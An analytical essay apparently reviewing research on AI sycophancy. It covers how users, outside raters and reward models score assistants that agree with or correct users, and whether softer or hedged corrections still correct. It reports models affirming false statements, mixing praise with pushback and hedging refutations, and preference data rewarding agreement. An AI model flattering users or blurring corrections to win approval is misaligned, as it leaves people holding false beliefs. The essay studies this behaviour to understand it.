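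The gradient is only suggestive. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so roughly six of the eight levels differ by only fractions of a percentage point. The researchers didn't ask the workers what they believed, which would have been a more direct test. The researchers also acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true. The hardest level includes the claim that learning a foreign language improves critical thinking, and a worker who agreed with the user about that wasn't obviously fooled. A few true claims at the hard end would make sycophantic replies look more successful there, even if no worker was ignorant or offended.

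Rudeness doesn't explain well why the reward model rejected the bare corrections 95% of the time, either. They were milder than reply A, and one of them, "That seems wrong to me," is closer to a hedge than a rebuke. But they gave no reason to believe them, and the reward model compared them with a whole persuasive paragraph. Reply A at least adds that people use all of their brain. We don't know whether people would reject the bare corrections as often, because the crowdworkers never saw them.

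### Advice about one's own conflict

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *ELEPHANT*, describes two experiments that put participants closer to the position of the user receiving the response.

In the first experiment, 804 people read about a dispute from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that the poster was in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster, then read and rated an AI reply that told them they were either right or wrong.

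In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds, so the raters were the users themselves. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with the agreeing AI than with the disagreeing one.

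| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Both groups rated agreement higher, even though it made them less willing to apologise or put things right. Among people who discussed their own conflict, quality ratings were 0.46 points higher for the agreeing AI on a seven-point scale, which is about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the uncertainty around that figure. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, someone who talked to the agreeing AI would give a higher rating than someone who talked to the disagreeing one about 59% of the time. That matches the share in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.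 The tasks are so different that the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a modest difference in users' ratings is enough to produce preferences as large as those in training data.

The stand-in raters and the user-raters gave almost the same premium for quality and for future use, so imagining the conflict was apparently enough to produce it. This is mildly reassuring for companies that rely on stand-ins, although the stand-ins read a single reply and the users had a whole conversation.

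Participants may have rated the agreeing AI higher because they believed it, rather than because the disagreeing AI offended them. Those who talked to the agreeing AI were more convinced afterwards that they had behaved well. They also called it "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as those who talked to the disagreeing AI. The trust ratings also fit this explanation. Participants rated both the AI's morals (whether it was considerate and truthful, and had goodwill and integrity) and its competence (whether it was capable and dependable). Offence should mainly have lowered the moral ratings, but both ratings were lower for the disagreeing AI by similar amounts. A halo effect could produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence against offence.

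The second experiment is also a flawed test of how people respond to correction. The disagreeing model condemned whatever the user had done, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some users had probably acted reasonably and were right to rate the AI lower. The first experiment found the same 9% difference and mostly avoids this problem, because the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

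The work later appeared in *Science*, where Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

### Asking about respect as well as approval

To test whether rudeness lowers a correction's score, researchers need the same person to rate the correction's rudeness and score it, as in Martel and colleagues' study of Twitter comments. Among studies of AI assistants, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) has the most similar design.

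In that study, participants talked with an AI that was objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or left at its default, and rated it for respect, satisfaction and trust. The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one, and also scored significantly lower than the default and mildly sycophantic versions. The default didn't differ significantly from either sycophantic version on any of the three measures, perhaps because it was already fairly sycophantic.

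Users do seem to feel less respected by the objective version, but the study compares average ratings between versions, which doesn't show that feeling less respected made people less satisfied. Testing that would require checking whether the participants who gave low ratings for respect also gave low ratings for satisfaction, and even then a halo effect could account for the link. People didn't cut their conversations with the objective version short, averaging 3.57 exchanges with it and 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic version.

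In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed an issue with a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or gave a balanced account. They trusted the opposing chatbot least, with an average score of 4.56. They trusted the balanced chatbot (5.49) at least as much as the one that reinforced their view (5.17).

In their comments, participants tended to praise the opposing chatbot's reasoning, but three found it pushy or rigid. One participant called it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". An assistant trying to protect this user's face would give way, but doing so made the chatbot less credible.

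In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), some people who received feedback from a deliberately direct chatbot described feeling "insulted" and "annoyed". But they may have objected to its manner rather than to being challenged.

### Outsiders and users compared

Outside raters seem largely indifferent to whether an assistant agrees with the user, while users and people who imagine themselves as users prefer one that agrees with them. Politeness theory predicts this difference, but that doesn't establish that the difference measures hurt feelings.

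The evidence isn't strong enough to show that outside readers and users rate challenges differently, and the two groups may differ less than they appear to. No single experiment gave both groups the same replies. The preference that Cheng and colleagues found among users was about a third of a standard deviation, and Study 2 of the Social Sycophancy Scale could have missed a penalty almost that large among outside readers.

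If outside readers and users do rate assistants differently, the cause could be flattery rather than disagreement. Rehani and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be harder for the person receiving it to see, because people who think they have made a good point take praise for it as accurate. Outside readers in their study distrusted a fawning chatbot, while participants in Cheng and colleagues' study described an AI instructed to side with them as fair. The two groups could react identically to a challenge and still give different ratings, because outsiders discount flattery and users don't.

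Whatever the reason for the difference, a company choosing raters can expect outsiders to reward flattery less than users do when the subject is a quarrel or a moral choice. Outsiders don't have this advantage on factual questions if they can't tell which reply is true, and the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study had to judge without looking anything up.

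## Whether a softer tone wins approval back

If users dislike being challenged because of how an assistant words the challenge, a gentler version of the same correction should score higher. Testing this requires two versions that differ only in tone. Several experiments have varied how politely robots and chatbots speak, and people usually rate the gentler machine higher. But the gentler version often also makes a weaker claim or gives more reasons, and either difference could explain the higher rating. The machines in these experiments gave advice, asked questions or discussed opinions, but none corrected a factual mistake.

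### Advice from a robot

Torrey, Fussell and Kiesler (2013), in *How a robot should give advice*, tried two ways of making help sound less like an order, hedging it ("Maybe you can try X") and adding discourse markers (words such as "now" that smooth speech without adding information). IEEE Spectrum reports that Torrey drew on recordings of expert bakers advising less experienced volunteers. Participants watched videos of human and robot helpers giving advice with or without the extra words.

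Viewers found human and robot helpers more considerate and likeable, and less controlling, when they used hedges or discourse markers. Discourse markers had a larger effect when a robot used them than when a person did.

These viewers were onlookers, much like outside raters. The design also comes close to holding content fixed, because the extra words don't change which step the helper recommends. The result for discourse markers is more useful here because "now", unlike a hedge, doesn't make advice any less certain. That loss of certainty matters little in cooking advice, where "maybe try X" still plainly recommends X, but in a correction the "maybe" would apply to the judgment that the user is wrong.

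Strait, Canning and Scheutz (2014), in *Let Me Tell You!*, pointed out that Torrey's evidence came only from people watching someone else get advice, and used drawing lessons to compare onlookers with people being taught. Of their 45 participants, 15 watched videos of robots instructing another person, 15 did the drawing themselves with a robot on a screen, and 15 did it with a robot in the room. Everyone heard both direct and indirect instructions. To draw a koala's nose, the direct robot told people to sketch an oval in a certain place, while the indirect one started with "Great!" and said "let's sketch" the same oval.

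Twelve of the 15 onlookers preferred the indirect style. In each of the two groups of learners, who did the drawing, nine of 15 preferred the direct style. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between onlookers and learners in only about one in 70 such experiments. Onlookers also rated the indirect robot as more considerate, while learners' ratings of the two styles didn't differ significantly. The groups were less divided on liking and control, and the 45 participants overall rated the indirect robot as more likeable and less controlling.

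The onlookers here cared more about manners than the learners did, although politeness theory suggests that people mind bluntness more when it is directed at them. Perhaps the onlookers had little else to judge, while the learners needed the next instruction. Brown and Levinson allow for blunt speech between people working on a task together. If onlookers and users differ in the same way with chatbots, outside raters could train an assistant to be more courteous than its users want. The evidence is thin, though. Of the 30 learners, 18 preferred directness, which could easily be chance, and the instructions for drawing a koala didn't contradict anything the learners believed.

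*Face-work for Human-Agent Joint Decision-Making* (2020) mentions an experiment in which a robot disagreed with participants, who felt more positive about it when its voice came from a separate box. A chatbot could distance itself in a similar way by attributing the correction to neurologists, while still telling the user they are wrong.

### Praise with and without agreement

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied what a chatbot said separately from how warmly it said it. Their 224 American participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers picked this topic because opinions split fairly evenly in a pretest, with 45% positive and 40% negative.

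The chatbot opened with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either argued only for the participant's side or kept presenting both benefits and risks. It also either praised the participant, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or kept a neutral, professional tone. Each participant used one of the four resulting versions.

Afterwards, participants rated how artificial, insincere or eager to please the chatbot had seemed. The researchers reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7, where higher means more authentic.

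| What the chatbot argued | With praise | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's side only | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Both sides throughout | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Praise lowered the agreeing chatbot's authenticity score by 0.54 points and raised the balanced one's by 0.32. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.033). Judging by the uncertainty around each average, the drop is nearly twice its standard error, while the rise is only slightly larger than its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence that praise hurts an agreeing chatbot than that it helps a balanced one.

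Sun and Wang also estimated how each version affected trust, by way of participants' other impressions. They used mediation analysis, which multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect on trust = (effect of the version on an impression) × (change in trust per point of that impression)

One of these impressions was reactance, the irritation and fault-finding people show when they feel pushed. Participants averaged 2.75 for reactance with the balanced chatbot and 2.09 with the agreeing one. By lowering reactance, agreement raised trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.25 points. Another impression was social presence, the sense of human contact, which averaged 4.10 with praise and 3.56 without. By increasing social presence, praise raised trust by 0.16 points.

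The effect of praise on the third impression, authenticity, was 0.16 points lower for the agreeing chatbot than for the balanced one. Dividing this difference in proportion to the authenticity scores gives a loss of about 0.10 points for the agreeing chatbot and a gain of about 0.06 for the balanced one.

These estimates are encouraging for friendly disagreement. Praise raised trust in the balanced chatbot by about 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22 points, close to the 0.25 points the chatbot lost by provoking more reactance. Yet praise did not significantly reduce reactance (p = 0.115). It seems to have given people another reason to trust the chatbot while leaving them about as irritated. A softened correction might likewise regain a rater's approval without offending them any less, so a better score wouldn't prove that the original problem was offence.

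Praise may have slightly increased trust in responses that agreed with the user, even though it made them seem less authentic. The estimated loss from seeming fake was about 0.10 points, while the estimated gain from social presence was 0.16. This comparison is crude because it combines estimates from separate models. The link between each impression and trust is also only a correlation between answers to the same questionnaire, which a halo effect could produce.

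Participants were often sceptical of the chatbot that combined praise with agreement. Twenty-six expressed doubts about it, and one compared it to a "yes man". Agreement in a neutral tone was harder to spot. One participant said the chatbot seemed to agree because "I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". Of the four versions, the neutral one that agreed most often left people with the same opinion or a stronger one (73%, compared with 57% for the balanced chatbot in a neutral tone). Reply D, which offers exercises for the supposedly idle 90% of the brain, also agrees in a neutral tone.

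In this experiment, content varied along with tone. GPT-4o wrote its replies live, and the neutral version was also more formal, although every version drew on the same background material. The difference in tone may also have been small. Participants rated the praising chatbot 4.97 for warmth and compliments and the neutral one 4.81. Sun and Wang report this difference as significant, but based on the uncertainties they give, it is only about as large as its standard error.

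The balanced chatbot also never told anyone they were wrong. Giving both sides is honest when the subject is self-driving cars, but doing so with the brain myth would produce something like the hedged reply C.

### Suggesting instead of forbidding

*Polite But Boring?* reports larger effects of tone. Its 158 participants imagined that they were about to break a resolution, for example by ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. They told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to talk them out of it in one of three styles:

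- Direct: "You should not use a hosepipe", followed by an order to use a watering can.
- Polite: "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal", followed by a suggestion.
- Verbal leakage: the chatbot lets its disapproval slip, hesitates, and then corrects itself with a milder suggestion.

Participants rated the message from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how it affected their plans. The last row of the table gives the share of these descriptions that the researchers coded as showing an intention to change.

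| Reaction | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite chatbot caused less anger than either of the others and seemed more persuasive. It scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on persuasiveness than the direct one. If we again assume the ratings follow bell curves, a person who got the polite message would give it a higher persuasiveness rating than a person who got the direct message would give theirs about 72% of the time. That is well above the 59% of untied comparisons that the more agreeable response won in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

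The messages differed in more than politeness, however. The direct chatbot forbade the plan and ordered another, giving no reasons in the published examples. The polite one made a suggestion, and in several examples it also gave a reason, such as that vegetables would be healthier or that cycling would cut emissions. GPT-4o generated the wording from instructions about style, so the researchers didn't keep the explanation constant. The direct messages might have been more persuasive if they had included reasons.

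The feedback was also about behaviour, not factual error. The scenarios had already told participants that their plan went against a recommendation they had decided to follow. "You should not" presses people to act differently, which threatens negative face, and "have you considered" relieves that pressure. Reply A says that people use all of their brain, but it doesn't press the user to do anything. Factual corrections carry less of this pressure, so softening them has less of it to remove.

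One participant nevertheless described the reaction that the hypothesis about raters requires. After receiving the direct message, this participant wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". In most other evidence, people who reject a correction may simply not believe it, but this person believed the message and resisted it anyway. However, this is only one comment, and the situation was imaginary.

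As its title suggests, the study also found a drawback to politeness. Participants called the polite chatbot "bland", "generic" and "monotone", and one said they would probably forget what it had told them. They found it less surprising than the other two, though some people who used the direct chatbot were unpleasantly surprised by how bossy it was. When participants rated whether the message had caught their attention and made them stop and think, the three styles scored about the same, between 3.28 and 3.48. The evidence that politeness reduces engagement therefore comes mainly from the comments.

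### When politeness sounds condescending or insincere

The experiment that controlled wording best involved no disagreement. In *Exploring How Politeness Impacts the User Experience of Chatbots*, Bowman, Cooney and colleagues (2024) compared three mood-logging chatbots. All three asked about the same things, and the researchers wrote every message in advance. The direct chatbot opened with "Rate your mood on a scale of 1-5." The apologetic one began "Sorry to bother you, but would you mind logging your mood". The warm one said "Great to see you!" and that it would "love to know".

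Each of 39 young adults tried all three, pretending to have had a pleasant day, and rated them from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Direct | Apologetic | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 5.13 | 5.64 | 6.05 |
| Liking | 3.46 | 3.97 | 4.77 |
| Trust | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.21 |
| Satisfaction | 3.92 | 4.26 | 5.08 |

Participants found both the warm and the apologetic chatbots more polite than the direct one. But while the warm chatbot scored significantly higher than the direct one on eight of nine measures of the experience, all except ease of use, the apologetic chatbot didn't score significantly higher on any of the nine.

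In interviews, many participants called the apologetic chatbot condescending. Some said that people would have chosen to install such an app, so it had no need to apologise for doing its job. Others objected to its closing remark, "That wasn't too hard was it", which could hurt someone who had just described a terrible day. The warm chatbot also put some people off. When it said an answer would be helpful for it to know, one participant wondered, "What are you doing with my data?"

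These reactions suggest that an assistant should be careful with apologies. A user who asks a question has invited an answer, so "Sorry to contradict you" may seem as unnecessary as "Sorry to bother you". The thanks in reply B are closer to the warm chatbot's manner than an apology is. But B also says that many people have heard the claim, which a user could find either reassuring or condescending. The mood experiment can't show which is more likely, because its chatbots never told anyone they were wrong.

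A softer tone may not remove some kinds of condescension. In *Polite But Boring?*, several people found the polite chatbot patronising, and one said it sounded "like I hadn't thought of that before". Another participant felt that the direct chatbot took them for an idiot. Both messages implied that the user needed to be told something, as a correction also does. Gentle wording can draw attention to this by treating the user as fragile.

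An assistant can also seem insincere by trying too hard not to impose. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 31 people in Korea discuss three moral dilemmas with GPT-4o, such as whether to tell a friend that their fiancé had been unfaithful. In one conversation, the model praised the participant's choice and disparaged the alternatives. In another, it withheld judgment and stressed that the decision was theirs. In the third, it set out the pros and cons of both options and asked whether the participant had considered them.

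Withholding judgment protects negative face, but most participants found it insincere, as if the model had given up on advising them. One complained of a lack of sincerity "like 'whatever choice you make is up to you'". Others took the model's silence as tacit approval. Politeness theory ranks leaving the point out as the safest option for the hearer's face, but these participants had asked for advice and felt they had received too little.

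Participants found the challenging questions confrontational at first. Later, they said the questions had helped them consider other views and refine their own, and many compared the experience to talking to a real friend. They also scored higher for open-minded thinking after the challenge. They averaged 5.18 out of 7 on the scale's measure of freedom from dogmatism, compared with 4.09 after praise and 4.29 after noncommittal replies.

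If raters choose between two replies immediately after reading them, the preference data may reflect their early discomfort and miss the later appreciation. But Ryu and colleagues didn't ask for approval ratings, so it isn't clear whether participants would have scored the challenging version higher even at the end. The versions also differed in content, and the study didn't include a blunt challenge to compare with the questions.

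Participants' preferences depended partly on how certain they were. Those who had made up their minds wanted validation, while undecided participants preferred to be challenged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in preference datasets. When users had made a valid claim, raters favored agreement more strongly if the users seemed closed to disagreement. Softer wording may do little to win approval from people who want support, because they object to the disagreement itself.

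### How much softening would have to recover

None of these experiments asked outside raters to score the same factual correction in blunt and softened wording. Torrey and colleagues' experiment comes closest in its choice of raters and in keeping the content fixed, but its helpers gave instructions rather than factual corrections. The onlookers in Bode and colleagues' experiment did read factual corrections, and found the sympathetic and plain versions about equally civil, but these were replies between people, and the onlookers didn't rate their quality.

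Given these two experiments, outside raters would probably prefer reply B to reply A, but only slightly. Politeness helped more when the comparison was a machine that gave orders or read out bare prompts. Reply A is plain, but it includes an explanation and doesn't tell the user what to do, so a softer tone has less to improve.

Even a small benefit from a softer tone could matter, depending on the size of the penalty for contradicting the user. In HH-RLHF, when only one of two responses agreed inappropriately, raters chose it 58% of the time. If reply D beat reply A at that rate, a reward model would score D ln(0.58/0.42) ≈ 0.32 higher than A. Reply B would need the same lead over A to match D, which means beating A in 58% of comparisons.

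If B beat A in only 54% of comparisons, it would score about 0.16 higher than A. Softening would then have recovered half of the penalty, but D would still beat B 54% of the time. Comparing only A with B would not reveal the remaining penalty.

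## Whether a hedged correction still corrects

Reply C says the 90% figure "may be an oversimplification". A rater might prefer this to the blunt reply A, since people often prefer gentler messages. But a hedge can leave the user uncorrected, depending on how they interpret "may be" and whether they notice those words at all.

### Doubt or tact

A friend who says, "You have possibly made a big mistake," may be unsure, or she may be certain and trying to be kind. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, tested how people understand such sentences. They gave 112 business students in Leeds eight statements containing either "possibly" or "probably". Four were neutral, such as a forecast of snow in Scotland, and four threatened the listener's face, including the one about the mistake. For each statement, the students judged how well each probability from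 10% to 100% matched what the speaker might have in mind.

The students' best match for "possibly" averaged 58% in neutral statements and 70% in face-threatening ones. For "probably", it rose from 67% to 80%. The students apparently attributed some of the uncertainty to politeness. But they may also have thought that a friend's mistake was more likely than a major snowstorm, whatever the wording.

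In a second experiment, Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), addressed this problem by comparing two medical conditions that were about equally common in France. They asked 810 adults to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and the same about deafness. Participants matched probabilities to the doctor's words as before, then said whether the doctor was unsure or being tactful. The researchers excluded another 131 people who did not consider deafness the worse news.

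| What "possibly" expressed | Insomnia: share of listeners | Insomnia: best-matching probability | Deafness: share of listeners | Deafness: best-matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 83% | 57% | 40% | 55% |
| Tact | 17% | 71% | 60% | 74% |
| All listeners | 100% | 59% | 100% | 67% |

People who took "possibly" as a sign of doubt judged deafness and insomnia about equally probable, and so did people who took it as tact. Deafness seemed more probable overall because more people thought the doctor was being tactful about it. If only 17% had thought so, the average for deafness would have been 0.17 × 74 + 0.83 × 55 ≈ 58%, almost the same as for insomnia.

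The participants decided for themselves what the doctor meant, so the experiment can't show whether they did so before or after judging how likely deafness was. Someone who already thought deafness was likely might have concluded that the doctor was trying to soften the bad news.

Even the listeners who thought the doctor was being tactful took the doctor to mean a probability of only about 74%. If users interpret replies to the brain question the same way, a user who recognizes reply C's hedge as politeness will still think the assistant gives the 90% figure some chance of being right. That would be better than the 40% belief in the truth assumed for a hedge in the earlier worked example. But the listeners were estimating what the doctor thought, and a user can understand what an assistant thinks without agreeing.

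People who adjust for tact are often right to do so. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to warn a friend about a used car with a 50% chance of breaking down and an investment with a 50% chance of losing value. Participants picked one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", then gave their reason. Across the two scenarios, those who wanted to be tactful understated the risk 39% of the time, compared with 10% for those who wanted to be informative.

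People who wanted to avoid blame for a wrong prediction understated the risk 44% of the time. This suggests that people may hedge to protect themselves, as well as out of doubt or tact.

### When listeners mistake tact for doubt

People who notice tact don't always adjust for it. In the doctoral thesis *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension of Health Information*, Clelland (2022) tested statements such as "a few people suffer deafness". Readers found the phrase tactful when the side effect was severe, but didn't judge the side effect any more likely.

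Indirect wording can make a message seem less certain. *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news* (Clelland and Haigh, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Holtgraves and Perdew. Participants wrote, in their own words, that drinking might be the reason a friend was failing at university. They rarely used words like "possibly", but they were more indirect when addressing the friend than when telling somebody else. Other participants then read the messages. The more indirect a message was, the less likely they thought drinking was to be the cause.

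In their 2005 paper, Bonnefon and Villejoubert warned that people could mistake a polite hedge in a correction for real doubt. An employee who is sure that the boss is wrong may say "possibly" to avoid being rude. If the boss hears doubt, the mistaken belief survives, and a boss surrounded by polite employees may become overconfident. They didn't test this prediction, but an assistant that hedges when it corrects experts would put those experts in the boss's position.

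People seem to read an AI's hedges as doubt when they have no reason to think it is being polite. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it about 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when it was hedged. They relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", about as often as on confident ones, which suggests that reply A's "That's false" doesn't need a "definitely".

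This experiment can't show how people read a hedged correction, because people don't lose face by not knowing the capital of Palau. The participants also had no answer of their own to defend, and the game didn't penalize them for looking one up. But a user who believes that 90% of the brain is idle might keep that belief if the assistant sounds unsure.

### What models write when the user is wrong

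*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) examines these problems in real AI responses. The researchers made false statements by filling in wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions. One statement was that sunspots increase every hundred years. They gave the statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba to seven models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 4, Gemma 4 E4B, Aya Expanse 32B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5.

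Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student wanted search terms for studying it or a professor wanted academic papers about it. The request for brain exercises resembles the student's and professor's prompts, because the user assumes something false while asking for something else.

The researchers then labelled individual phrases in the responses:

| Type of phrase | Examples |
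|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false", "there is a major error" |
| Indirect pushback | "needs a minor adjustment", "is contested", "the accurate answer is actually..." |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | "validates your finding" |

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did most of the labelling. Two native speakers of each language checked its labels on 200 lines. Its labels matched theirs well for explicit refutation (kappas of 0.75 to 0.86) but less well for indirect pushback (0.55 to 0.69), so the figures for indirect pushback are less reliable.

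The models pushed back in 65.3% of their responses to information-seeking prompts. They mixed pushback with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of all responses to these prompts, so about 45% of the responses that pushed back also affirmed the error in some way. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its responses. Most models usually put the affirmation first, so a reader who stopped early would see only the affirmation.

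Typically, fewer than half of the responses that pushed back contained an explicit refutation. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most contained only indirect pushback.

The same models explicitly refuted the same statements more often when asked whether they were true, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the vaguer wording. A user who takes that wording as a sign of doubt may misjudge how the model would answer if asked.

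The wording also depended on the claim's apparent source. Models pushed back less when the user attributed a statement to a textbook than to a friend, and they tended to refute students more explicitly than professors. Brown and Levinson's formula would predict this, since an expert has more face to lose. But a professor's word is also some evidence that a statement is true, so the models may have been giving weight to expertise rather than being polite.

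Starting a model's response with "Wait a minute", or a translation of it, made the model more direct without retraining. Across 500 information-seeking prompts for each model and language, the models pushed back more often and used less praise, confirmation and indirect wording, but they also challenged some true statements.

### Whether readers take the correction in

To see whether the wording mattered to readers, the researchers recruited 300 crowdworkers, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Participants played the student and picked the best search terms from a model's response. They also rated the accuracy of the student's statement before and after reading the response. Each participant saw five false statements and only one kind of response: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone.

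Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably made beliefs more accurate. After reading indirect pushback, English speakers called the false statement inaccurate in 28.7% of their ratings, compared with 46.7% after explicit refutation. The German figures were 28.6% and 43.8%.

These differences are imprecise because each condition had only about 25 people per language. If every rating were independent, the 18-point gap in English would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The real margin is probably larger because each person gave five ratings. The similar gap in German makes chance a less likely explanation.

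The comparison also doesn't isolate hedging. Responses in the explicit condition contained several refuting phrases and could contain indirect pushback too, while those in the indirect condition had at most two lines of pushback. Readers of explicit refutations may have learned more partly because they had more chances to notice that something was wrong. "Indirect pushback" also includes phrases like "the accurate answer is actually...", which are much firmer than reply C, so a condition that used only hedges might have done worse.

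Even when a response explicitly refuted a statement, English speakers didn't call the statement inaccurate in 53% of their ratings. The models' responses to information-seeking prompts averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback, and participants were busy looking for search terms. Offence is unlikely to explain the result, because the error was attributed to an imaginary student. An assistant could probably help such readers more by shortening the response or placing the correction prominently than by changing its tone.

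Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only responses that affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly changed beliefs significantly. The paper cites work that describes Chinese as a language of high-context cultures, where people tend to communicate more implicitly, so its speakers might be better at recognising an indirect correction. But that doesn't explain why indirect pushback without affirmation had no significant effect.

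The Chinese participants were also more educated than the other groups and read different statements and responses. With only five statements per language, one or two unusual responses could have produced the result. The result is a good reason not to assume that the English pattern holds everywhere, but it is weak evidence that Chinese readers prefer or need indirectness.

### Whether raters reward a hedge

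Training could still push assistants towards hedging if raters gave hedged corrections higher scores. Participants in *Pushback in a Haystack* rated how clear and helpful each response was, but the paper doesn't report those ratings, which could have shown whether they liked the indirect responses better.

In older data, raters and a reward model both disfavoured hedges. Zhou and colleagues tested an openly available reward model by giving it a question about a capital city and the opening of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula that links reward scores to raters' choices, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. But these openings contained no answer, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the model would score complete responses.

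The preference data behind that reward model showed a far smaller difference. Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets for expressions of uncertainty and found them in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also preferred plain texts to those with emphatic phrases like "I'm certain".

Raters may have rejected the hedged texts because they were less accurate, rather than because they were hedged. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on exam questions in 2023, hedged answers were correct 32% of the time and confident ones 53%. Some of the choices in the datasets may also not have come from people, since one of the four datasets is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise".

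This work covers models from 2023 and preference data that is at least as old. It also concerns hedging in an assistant's own answers, not in its corrections of the user. More recently, in *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues found the opposite tendency in HH-RLHF, one of the same four datasets, where preferred responses were indirect somewhat more often than rejected ones.

Both findings could be correct, because the researchers measured different things. Zhou and colleagues looked for phrases expressing uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure". Cheng and colleagues' measure of indirectness also counts vague suggestions. Raters may dislike an assistant that seems not to know a fact, but like one that offers advice without insisting on it. Length could also have contributed to the difference, since longer responses have more room for suggestions and neither comparison controlled for length.

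Sounding unsure about a fact may lower reply C's score. But C contradicts the user less than reply A does, and in HH-RLHF greater agreement added about 0.36 to a reward model's score. If picking hedged texts "9% less often" means a split of 45.5% to 54.5%, the hedge would lower the score by about 0.18. The two figures come from different kinds of comparison, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give C's real score, but they do show that C could plausibly score higher or lower than A.

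### Keeping the verdict while softening the reply

Clelland and Haigh's own experiment provides the best evidence that courtesy like reply B's leaves a message intact. They asked about 200 people with no experience as health professionals to write a letter giving a diagnosis to either the patient or the patient's family doctor. Letters to patients were longer and contained more phrases such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but no more hedges such as "possibly". The writers were evidently considerate without making the diagnosis sound less certain.

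A second group then rated the letters for politeness, certainty and directness, and estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. The extra courtesy didn't change how they understood the diagnosis. It apparently didn't make the letters seem more polite either, so it may have been too slight to help or harm. Bode and colleagues' Twitter experiment is closer to a factual correction, and there too onlookers ended up with about the same beliefs whether the opening was sympathetic or neutral.

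Neither experiment involved an AI assistant, so the claim that B would correct the user about as well as A is an inference, though a fairly safe one. *Pushback in a Haystack* can't confirm it, because it excluded responses that combined explicit refutation with affirmation, which were too rare in its sample. B might not have belonged in that group anyway, because the paper counts praise and confirmation only when they are about the user's statement, and B thanks the user for the question.

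The claim that C would correct the user less well than B is also an inference, based on less direct evidence. In the crowdworker experiment, explicit refutation worked better than indirect pushback in long responses to English and German readers. C is only two sentences long, so a user would probably notice the hedge but could still believe that much of the brain is idle.

A hedge may do less harm when it comes with a firm verdict. The hedged comments in Martel and colleagues' experiment still cited Snopes, and they changed people's views about as much as the direct ones. An assistant could write, "I don't know where you read this, but the 90% figure is false. People use all of their brain." This admits uncertainty about the user's source without casting doubt on the correction. None of these experiments tested such a reply.

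If researchers still disputed the question, C's caution would be accurate and a flat refutation would mislead. But using the same words for tact makes real doubt harder to recognise. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, participants played 50 rounds of the trivia game and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. In five of the first 20 rounds, the AI hedged correct answers. Participants chose correctly 66% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds, and 98% of the time once the AI hedged only wrong answers. They recovered because they found out when they had misread a hedge. A user who takes "may be an oversimplification" as real doubt usually gets no such feedback.

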